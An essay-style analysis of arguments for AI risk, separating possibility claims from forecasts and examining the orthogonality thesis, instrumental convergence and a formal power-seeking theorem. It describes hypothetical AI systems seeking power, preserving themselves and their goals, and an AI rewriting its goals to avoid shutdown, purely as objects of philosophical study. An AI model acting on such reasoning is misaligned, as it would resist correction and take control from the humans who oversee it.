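# Possibility claims and predictions in arguments for AI risk

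## What the argument claims is possible, and what it predicts

Arguments for AI risk are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed the best-known one in writings between 2008 and 2014. It concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals and take power from humans to reach them. It does not cover harm from people who misuse AI or from ordinary human error.

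Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. They present it as four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. Laid out as premises, the argument has roughly five steps:

1. Highly capable AI systems can have dangerous goals.
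2. Most goals give an AI system reasons to seek power.
3. Training may produce such goals in real systems.
4. Companies or governments will build and deploy systems that have them.
5. Those systems will take power from humans, and catastrophe will follow.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a person who has to put fuel in the car to reach another city. Being in the other city is the final goal (or closer to it), and getting fuel is the instrumental one. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve one's goals. Much of it is harmless, such as a student saving money, but the harmful kind takes that ability away from humans.

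Superintelligence is AI with far greater cognitive powers than the smartest people. The word suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, which the argument does not need to assume, and Bales and colleagues think "supercapability" would be a better label. The argument concerns skill at tasks that help in gaining power, such as making money on the stock market or developing weapons. The system need not be conscious, but it must be misaligned, meaning it has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend. In one small real case, designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it steered the boat in circles to collect points and did not win the race.

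The first two steps rest on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

### Four kinds of claim

The argument's five steps make different kinds of claims. A possibility claim is that something can exist or happen, with no statement of how likely it is. A convergence claim is that something holds for most members of a set. A conditional claim has the form "if this happens, then that will", and leaves open whether "this" ever happens. A predictive claim, or forecast, is about what will actually happen, usually with a probability and a date.

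| Kind of claim | Logical form | Bridge example | What would refute it | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An F can exist or happen | A bridge can collapse | A proof that it is impossible | One actual case, or a known mechanism |
| Convergence | Most members of set S have property F | Most overloaded bridges collapse | A fair count in which half or fewer do | Counts or proofs that cover the whole set |
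| Conditional | If A, then B | This bridge will collapse if lorries overload it | An overload that the bridge survives | Load calculations, tests on scale models |
| Predictive | B will happen by date t, with probability p | This bridge will collapse by 2030 | The bridge still standing after 2030 or, if p is below 100%, a poor record over many such forecasts | The state of the bridge, the traffic, whether anyone enforces a weight limit |

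A possibility claim is easy to establish and very hard to overturn. A single collapse proves that bridges can collapse, even if every other bridge stays up for a century. For the same reason, the claim gives a driver on the way to work almost no guidance.

Convergence claims are more informative, but they depend on which cases are counted. A claim about most overloaded bridges may be true or false depending on whether the count includes rope footbridges as well as motorway viaducts. The claim also allows for a few sturdy exceptions, so it does not settle whether any particular bridge will fail. Bales and colleagues raise this difficulty about AI. Even if power is useful for most possible goals, safety depends on whether it is useful for the goals that future systems actually have, which may not be typical.

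The conditional claim can remain true even if people heed it and prevent the outcome it warns of. Suppose an engineer reports that a bridge will collapse if lorries overload it, the town bans lorries, and the bridge stands for another fifty years. The engineer was still right. If the engineer had instead forecast a collapse by 2030, the same ban would have made the forecast false.

A forecast therefore has to take in what people will do, and a little arithmetic brings out how much hangs on that. Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "given":

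P(collapse) = P(overload) × P(collapse | overload) + P(no overload) × P(collapse | no overload)

Suppose the bridge has a 90% chance of collapsing by 2030 if lorries overload it and a 1% chance if they do not. The forecast chance of collapse is then about 5% if the chance of an overload is 5%, and about 72% if the chance of an overload is 80%. The engineering is the same in both cases. The forecasts differ because of how hauliers, police and the town council are expected to behave, which load calculations cannot predict.

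### Where the five steps fall

Step 1 of the argument for AI risk is a possibility claim, step 2 is a convergence claim, and step 4 is a forecast. Step 5 reads most naturally as a conditional claim that if people deploy such systems, catastrophe will follow.

Step 3 is harder to classify because "may" has two readings. It could mean only that training can produce dangerous goals, which is a possibility claim and needs one clear example to support it. Or it could mean that the training methods companies actually use have a substantial chance of producing such goals, which is a forecast. The argument needs the forecast, because the possibility claim doesn't support the "will" in step 4. Developers might be able to produce dangerous systems and still hardly ever do so.

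Other versions of the argument mix the four kinds in different proportions. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) uses just two premises. The first is a forecast that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful. The second is the conditional claim that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. A critic can accept either premise and reject the other. The paper defines a "survival story" as a possible future in which humanity survives the threat.

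In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made a related argument with the same structure. As Bales and colleagues present it, the argument starts from the forecast that there will be human-level AI before long. It then adds two conditionals. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that surpasses most humans, and if there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI far beyond human level. Each line is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". Some defeaters are disasters or shortages of resources, while others are motivational, such as people losing interest in the project or actively stopping it. Chalmers's argument therefore explicitly allows for human choice, and Bales and colleagues note that both Chalmers and Bostrom knew that a process can be possible without ever occurring.

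The 80,000 Hours guide is worded more loosely. It claims that humans "will likely" build advanced AI systems with long-term goals, that such systems "may" be inclined to seek power and aim to disempower humanity, that they "could" succeed, and that people "might" create them without enough safeguards. Its last core claim, that work on the problem is neglected and tractable, is about priorities. Only the first claim is worded as a forecast. If "may", "could" and "might" mean only that something is possible, the argument can conclude only that catastrophe is possible, however likely the first claim is. The guide also gives reasons for thinking some of the later steps are likely, and a stronger conclusion would have to rest on those reasons.

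*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks down an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, the premises of which cover the period to 2070. The resulting claims include that "some" capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals and that "some" capable, misaligned systems will seek power. These are forecasts, but a single system of each kind would make them true, so they are compatible with dangerous systems being rare. In 2022, Carlsmith estimated the chance of the argument's conclusion, an AI catastrophe by 2070, at more than 10%.

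Any argument about a technology that does not exist yet will probably have to mix claims about what is possible with predictions. This is fine, but a conclusion of one kind needs a further reason if its premises are of the other kind. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) illustrates this with a species that strives for its own extinction. Such a species is possible, but natural selection would be unlikely to produce one, so a biologist should not expect to find it. Training is also a selection process, so one would have to look at what it selects for. The paper then argues that training can still lead to dangerous goals. It rightly establishes the possibility first and then gives a separate reason to expect it.

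### Senses of "possible"

"Can" and "possible" have several meanings, and an argument may switch between them without changing its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples of impossibility claims that are true for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would violate the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out.

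Logical possibility is the least demanding sense. Its standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemology of modality, is consistency with the laws of logic. Physical possibility is consistency with the laws of nature. A bridge made of fog that carries a goods train is logically possible but not physically possible. Practical feasibility is stricter still, because people must be able to bring the thing about with the technology, money and time they have. A road bridge across the Atlantic may be physically possible, but it is not feasible.

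The orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects humans. The thesis therefore does not show that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips would be easy to build, or that a safe one would be.

Something is "possible for all we know", or epistemically possible, if a given body of information does not rule it out, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains. This kind of possibility therefore varies from person to person and over time. A driver who knows nothing about the bridge can say that it might be about to fall down, while an inspector who has just tested it thoroughly may not be able to say so. Something can also be possible in this sense but not in another, or the reverse. A mathematician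 who has neither a proof of a conjecture nor a counterexample can say that it might be true and might be false, although one of the two is mathematically impossible. Conversely, human beings could have failed to evolve, but that is not possible for all we know, because we know that they did evolve.

Epistemic possibility is weakly connected to probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one account on which a claim is epistemically possible for someone if its probability, given what that person knows, reaches some threshold. The threshold is unspecified and could be very low.

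"AI could destroy humanity" might mean that the idea contains no contradiction, that physics permits it, that people could build such a system with the means they have now or will have soon, or that nobody has yet ruled it out. The last can be true just because we know too little, and further research might make it false. That possibility may still be a good reason for caution, as it would be for a driver approaching an uninspected bridge, but it does not show that the disaster is likely.

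### Determinism, and two questions

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social outcomes, whatever people choose. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, report that science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other, has conclusively rejected this view. They also object to it on political grounds, because it makes the choices of powerful people look inevitable. Some critics have said that warnings about AI are technologically determinist.

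The social scientist danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, reduces determinism to the formula "if x, then y", where doing x makes the outcome y inevitable. Conditional claims have the same form, so the formula would count an engineer who is certain that overloading will bring down the bridge as a determinist. But the engineer may be giving the warning because the town can still keep the lorries off. Under the working definition above, the engineer is a determinist only if they add that the lorries will come whatever the town decides. As a remedy, boyd proposes thinking in probabilities, asking which futures a technology makes more or less likely. A conditional claim can also be stated as a probability, like the 90% in the bridge example.

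The first question about the argument for AI risk is where its versions move from one kind of claim to another, especially from "can" to "will", and whether their authors give a reason for the step. The second is whether critics who call the argument determinist have mistaken claims about possibility for forecasts, or have found a premise that leaves people no room to choose otherwise.

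## The orthogonality thesis as a claim about what can exist

The argument's first step, that highly capable AI systems can have dangerous goals, rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to a given end, without implying wisdom in choosing ends. He describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so a position on one axis does not fix the position on the other. Each point on the graph is a "logically possible artificial agent". One point might be a machine with little intelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another might be a superintelligence with the same goal.

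Bostrom allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. For a goal to count as an agent's own, it may also have to be connected to the agent's decision-making, which takes computing power. And an intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The phrase "more or less", which Bostrom uses twice in stating the thesis, allows for such exceptions.

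Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), is blunter and calls the thesis false if taken literally. Armstrong, a researcher at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. After these exclusions, the thesis has roughly this form:

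For almost every intelligence level *i* and final goal *g*, there is a possible agent with intelligence *i* and goal *g*.

The words "there is" make this a possibility claim. It requires only one possible design for each pair of intelligence level and goal, however strange or expensive. "Almost every" applies to the pairs, so the thesis is not about what most agents are like. Refuting it would require finding a large class of pairs that no possible agent could have. Evidence that such agents would be rare, or that nobody would build them, would not refute it. Bostrom allows in a footnote on practical difficulty that instilling a particular goal might be hard even if people already knew how to build the intelligence.

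### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky divides the thesis into a weak and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. He uses the field's standard example of an agent with a pointless goal, one that wants as many paperclips as possible. The weak form is that such an agent is possible, since a capable mind could work out how to make paperclips. The strong form adds that the agent need not be especially complicated, inefficient or confused about itself, and that any difficulty comes from the goal itself.

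He explains the strong form with a story about aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that did it for the money. The claim would be false if, for example, the first agent needed a mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that defect also limited its intelligence. Neither form covers goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

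The strong form is still about what can exist, but it also concerns how complicated the agent must be, which could affect how likely anyone is to build it. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, interprets it in terms of the length of computer code. If K stands for the length of the shortest program for something, the strong form implies roughly:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant

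Taylor thinks this is wrong, because some goals fit some minds better than others. As agents become more intelligent, they revise their concepts of what the world contains, and a goal stated in the old concepts may not translate neatly into the new ones. A paperclip is a natural category at about the human level of understanding, but it may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor also points out that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values. If an agent doubles the relative probability it gives to certain situations and halves the value it puts on every outcome in them, it will act exactly as before, so its behaviour isn't enough to fully separate its beliefs from its goals.

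Taylor offers these as intuitive arguments, and they count mainly against the strong form. They suggest that some combinations of intelligence and goal are awkward, but don't show that they are impossible. Taylor does suspect that a few goals may be incompatible with a realistic picture of the world, which would put more gaps in Bostrom's graph.

Yudkowsky contrasts both forms with what he calls "inevitablist" theses, on which an AI ends up with a particular goal no matter how people build it. A pessimistic example is that every AI will come to pursue only its own survival. An optimistic one is that an AI built to make paperclips will reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. The orthogonality thesis is incompatible with both. Yudkowsky also states that the thesis has no bearing on whether a human researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips,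 or a nice one.

### What the supporting arguments can prove

The simplest argument for the thesis is that there are very many possible minds. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but would be close neighbours in the space of all minds. Yudkowsky points out that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions. Only one of them has to fit for some possible mind to have a certain property, so anyone who claims that no mind has it must rule out all of them.

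A large space of possible minds need not include every kind of mind we can describe, though. There are infinitely many triangles, and none has four sides. Yudkowsky considers a similar objection, that the same argument would prove the existence of intelligent minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they might be weak or defective in other ways. He accepts that for someone who doubts the thesis, the size of the space supports at best an "ultraweak" version of it. The argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that an AI would resemble a person.

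Bostrom also draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know everything about goodness and have no desire to be good. This would answer one objection to the thesis, that great intelligence leads to certain beliefs and those beliefs produce certain motives.

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Because the thesis is a claim about what is possible, any one of these cases would be enough if it really is possible.

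Yudkowsky's use of Hume also helps answer the arithmetic objection. How many paperclips an action will produce is a question of fact, like whether it is sunny outside. An agent could choose its actions by answering such questions, without considering whether paperclips are worth having. Getting sums wrong will lead a mind to make bad plans, but having an odd goal does not prevent it from predicting the world as well as any other mind. It can also do science without valuing knowledge for its own sake, because science helps it make paperclips.

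The nearest thing to a proof of the orthogonality thesis comes from idealised agents. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that maximises a reward signal, and Armstrong describes it as the best such agent in theory. The description works with any reward, so the agent would pursue a reward for making paperclips with the same great skill as a reward for curing diseases.

No computer could run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run in principle need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong's construction also covers only goals whose achievement can be measured. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, one of the computable versions, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data. It would be hard to give it a goal that depends on, say, whether there are really diamonds in the world. He argues that nobody has given a reason why designers could scale such agents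 down to a realistic size if the goal were happiness but not if it were paperclips. That is a fair challenge to critics, but it doesn't prove that the scaling down would work.

In three steps, Armstrong tries to get from theory to machines that people could build. He starts with agents that could exist in our universe, whether or not anyone could make them. If something like AIXI, with unlimited resources, had to design a machine to achieve its goal in our world, that machine could exist here even though its designer could not. This argument has a gap, because the best possible machine for some goals might be rather stupid, as an opponent would say.

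Armstrong's list of what an opponent of the thesis must believe is more persuasive. The opponent must believe that, for some goal, a human society would fail to build a capable machine that pursues it, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. They must also believe that a rich society determined to achieve the goal directly would fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

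Armstrong then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists have had very different goals, and a digital copy of someone's brain would have that person's goals. To go beyond human goals, he imagines a program that combines a human-level planner, whose overriding goal is to survive, with a crude monitor that erases the planner unless some measurable quantity keeps rising. The planner would have to keep increasing that quantity to survive, so the program as a whole would pursue it.

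Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the last step, superintelligence. People would create a superintelligence through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might be unable to give it some goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Under "incompleteness", no superintelligence we designed could have certain large categories of goals. Under "convergence", all superintelligences we designed would end up with one of a small set of goals.

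He finds convergence very unlikely. Designers with a particular goal would try to make sure that the AI kept it, and convergence would require them to fail every time, even if they knew about the problem and tried to prevent it. He also considers an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. A human-level AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its own goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that nobody could build an oracle.

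Armstrong concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker. He says his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, although he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents, he defends the more modest claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's possible final goals.

### Would a superintelligence have to be good?

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) forecasts a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree on moral values if moral truths are as real as mathematical truths. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with even a very high chance of agreement. To refute it, a realist has to show that no highly intelligent agent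 could fail to be good.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. He says that for sufficient intelligence to guarantee moral behaviour, there would have to be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that knew it would have to act on it. The last condition is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement is tied to motivation. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

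In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards moral internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung believes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

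Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism does not refute the thesis. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and have no inclination to follow it. The internalist would say that the professor is only using moral words and not making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a superintelligence might tell people that killing is wrong and then kill them. Dung finds it "not comforting" that the internalist could say only that the superintelligence had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

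Bostrom makes a similar reply. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. *The Domain of Orthogonality* disputes this, arguing that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals. Bostrom's reply works if an agent can plan superbly without that faculty. Otherwise, the thesis fails for a great many bad goals.

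Another reply is that an agent would have no reason to give up its final goal. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips while it decides, so it will judge the proposal by which choice leads to more of them, and it will usually keep its old goal. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want anyone murdered.

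The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever AI could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which someone who believes in the Tall Order would deny. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks it should get a probability above zero. He thinks this possibility lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it.

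The Tall Order might not make people safe in any case. Häggström considers a possibility that Bostrom discusses, that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Some philosophers define intelligence or rationality "thickly", so that an agent with absurd goals does not count as intelligent or rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom leaves the question open, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure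 that captures the energy of a star, is equally powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

A milder objection would do more damage to the argument for AI risk. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, systems that became superintelligent would usually acquire moral abilities on the way. Dung notes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it makes immoral superintelligences unlikely but not impossible. But if they were very unlikely, there would be much less to worry about. Dung replies that moral ability differs from moral motivation, and that an AI could write the world's best ethics papers without caring about ethics.

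Other critics treat the thesis itself as a forecast. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the behaviour of robots, concludes that its data appear to challenge the thesis. On its interpretation, systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that such scenarios are unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values, in that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Both papers could be right about what to expect from real systems even if a possible agent exists for almost every pair on Bostrom's graph. According to Dung, to refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires having particular final goals.

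### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent usually has a reason to keep its final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that dealing with other agents can give an AI a reason to change its goal. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a mathematical statement of what an agent values.) In their opening story, programmers fear their paperclip-making AI and may switch it off. They would have no reason to believe a promise to look after them, so the AI rewrites its utility function so that it really does care about their wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they shut it down.

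An agent has reason to change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better. Miller and colleagues think this will usually be true only when the agent cares how others treat it and others can see at least part of its utility function. A more intelligent agent might make different changes, in which case its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. In a fiercely competitive world, agents that started with very different goals might end up with nearly the same ones.

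Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, but they do not mean Yudkowsky's strong form. Their distinction concerns the agent's surroundings:

- Strong: in every environment, almost every pair of intelligence level and final goal is possible.
- Weak: for almost every pair, there is some environment in which it is possible.

Their examples count only against the strong version. They accept that the weak version applies when an AI is by far the most powerful agent around and doesn't need to care how others treat it. Bostrom's "in principle" claim requires only the weak version, and in 2012 he had already described an agent that adopts a final goal of keeping its commitments so that others will trust it. Armstrong avoids the problem by making a claim only about which agents can exist, not about how an agent's goals and intelligence may change over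 time.

The published referees' reports on *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* contain two further replies. One referee asked why the AI could not simply behave differently and keep its old goal. The paper's answer is a case in which a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless its goal really changes. The referee accepted the case but doubted how far it generalised. Another referee pointed out that, at least in some cases, agents following updateless decision theory can act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to acting, without rewriting anything. At this referee's suggestion, Miller and colleagues added a sentence stating that their analysis does not weaken arguments about the risks of AGI.

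Not every intelligent agent would protect its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Only some possible agents meet that condition, so the stability of an AI's goals depends on its design.

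### Practical claims that do not follow from the thesis

Just before he states the thesis, Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, separate from the thesis. Armstrong, who defends the same thesis, leans toward the opposite view, writing that human goals are the easiest for us to understand and "hence the easiest to try and implement in AI". Both remarks are compatible with the thesis, because Bostrom's graph has no axis for difficulty. Deciding between them would take evidence about how developers give AI systems their goals.

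Yudkowsky lists some practical claims separately from the thesis. One is that people could develop AI in enough different ways to produce both systems with the values we want and systems without them. Another is that at least one feasible method would let designers choose an advanced AI's goal. These claims need separate support, because a mind could be possible in principle and still be beyond people's ability to build.

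*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that real training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce one. It predicts that the most successful systems would instead value intelligence itself, and it does not expect them to be kind to people. A defender of Bostrom's thesis could agree with all of this. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper accuses people who worry about AI of equivocating between the modest thesis and much stronger claims about what is likely.

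In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. He thought it plausible that only some goals could be stable in powerful, efficient systems, perhaps only those that concern the system's own sensory data, and that human values were more likely than paperclips to be among the impossible goals. If he is right, people who hope that the thesis is false may be hoping for a world in which powerful AI cannot hold human values.

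The thesis supports the limited conclusion, stated in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that a trained system's high intelligence does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. Armstrong describes the thesis's relevance for AI designers as "mainly limited to a warning" that they will have to work carefully on an AI's goals. But the thesis also allows for good goals, at high levels of intelligence as well as low ones, so Yudkowsky takes it to support two claims: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that if people try and fail, the AI will not become nice on its own.

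## Instrumental convergence as a claim about most goals

If an advanced AI system could have almost any final goal, we can predict little about what it will do from how intelligent it is. The second step of the argument for AI risk makes its behavior somewhat easier to predict by claiming that some things will probably be useful whatever the final goal is. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and an AI whose goal is to cure diseases could both use money and computing power, and both would be less likely to achieve their goals if someone switched them off.

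Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", such as drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This claim is conditional, and it leaves open how hard the drives would be to counteract and whether designers will counteract them.

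Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and has to resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. He uses the term "convergent instrumental values" instead, and discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal if it survives, keeps that goal, plans well, and has good tools and plenty of resources.

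In his full statement of the thesis, Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He thus infers what agents are likely to do from what would help them. Much of the later dispute is about whether usefulness is enough to predict behaviour.

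Bostrom adds several qualifications. Intelligence and technology have drawbacks, and an agent may be better off without more of them. A young sea squirt, for example, digests part of its brain after it settles permanently on a rock. An agent with rivals of similar power may find that more resources are not worth the effort of getting them, or that its rivals already have them. His case is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Even one that wanted only to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could check repeatedly that there really were 32. But it would do this only if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do the checking.

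He also warns that convergent reasons do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. People might predict that a superintelligence would pursue resources or safety but not how, because it could use methods that no human has thought of. He concludes only that we cannot "blithely assume" that an agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would leave human interests alone.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

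The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument for AI risk needs a much stronger thesis than the one its defenders usually support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would increase the chances of achieving an agent's final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
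- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is therefore true of him and money, but it does not imply that he will rob a bank. An argument from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit must add that nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain.

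We also have to assume that the useful thing is worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he values more than the money and would probably fail. He divides Bostrom's thesis in the same place as Thorstad, noting that "the AI will be incentivised to do this" can mean either that success would be useful to the AI or that trying would be rational for it. The claim about success is easier to establish, but only the claim about trying helps predict what the AI will do.

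A defender might reply that acquiring power would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence than it does for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says there will be few drawbacks is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because a very capable agent would get rich faster and fail less often, whatever it wanted. But greater ability would not reduce the kind of drawback that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks, which is that he would have to harm people he cares about.

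The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires an assumption about how far agents would go in seeking power. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, as most people do. Far fewer people would seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly any want total and permanent control over humanity. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing, so they don't hold back only because they expect to fail.

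To choose to disempower humanity, an AI would have to differ from most people in one of two ways. It might see little wrong with doing so (Thorstad calls this "catastrophic underweighting"), or it might want something else so much that the achievable gains outweighed the wrong ("rapid swamping"). Ordinary misalignment is not enough for either. For example, an AI that valued green-tea drinking slightly more than it should would be misaligned but not dangerous.

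Even Goal Realization may need more defense than it seems to. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, it means raising the probability of achieving the goal. Sharadin doubts that this or any other existing account can support the alarming conclusions.

### A theorem about optimal behaviour

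Several researchers have tried to formalize the thesis. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in that state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives later rewards. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now.

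A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents. They write V*(s) for the total that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards, and they define the power of being in that state as:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

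The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in that state and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ gets close to 1. The average covers many reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well on a wide range of goals.

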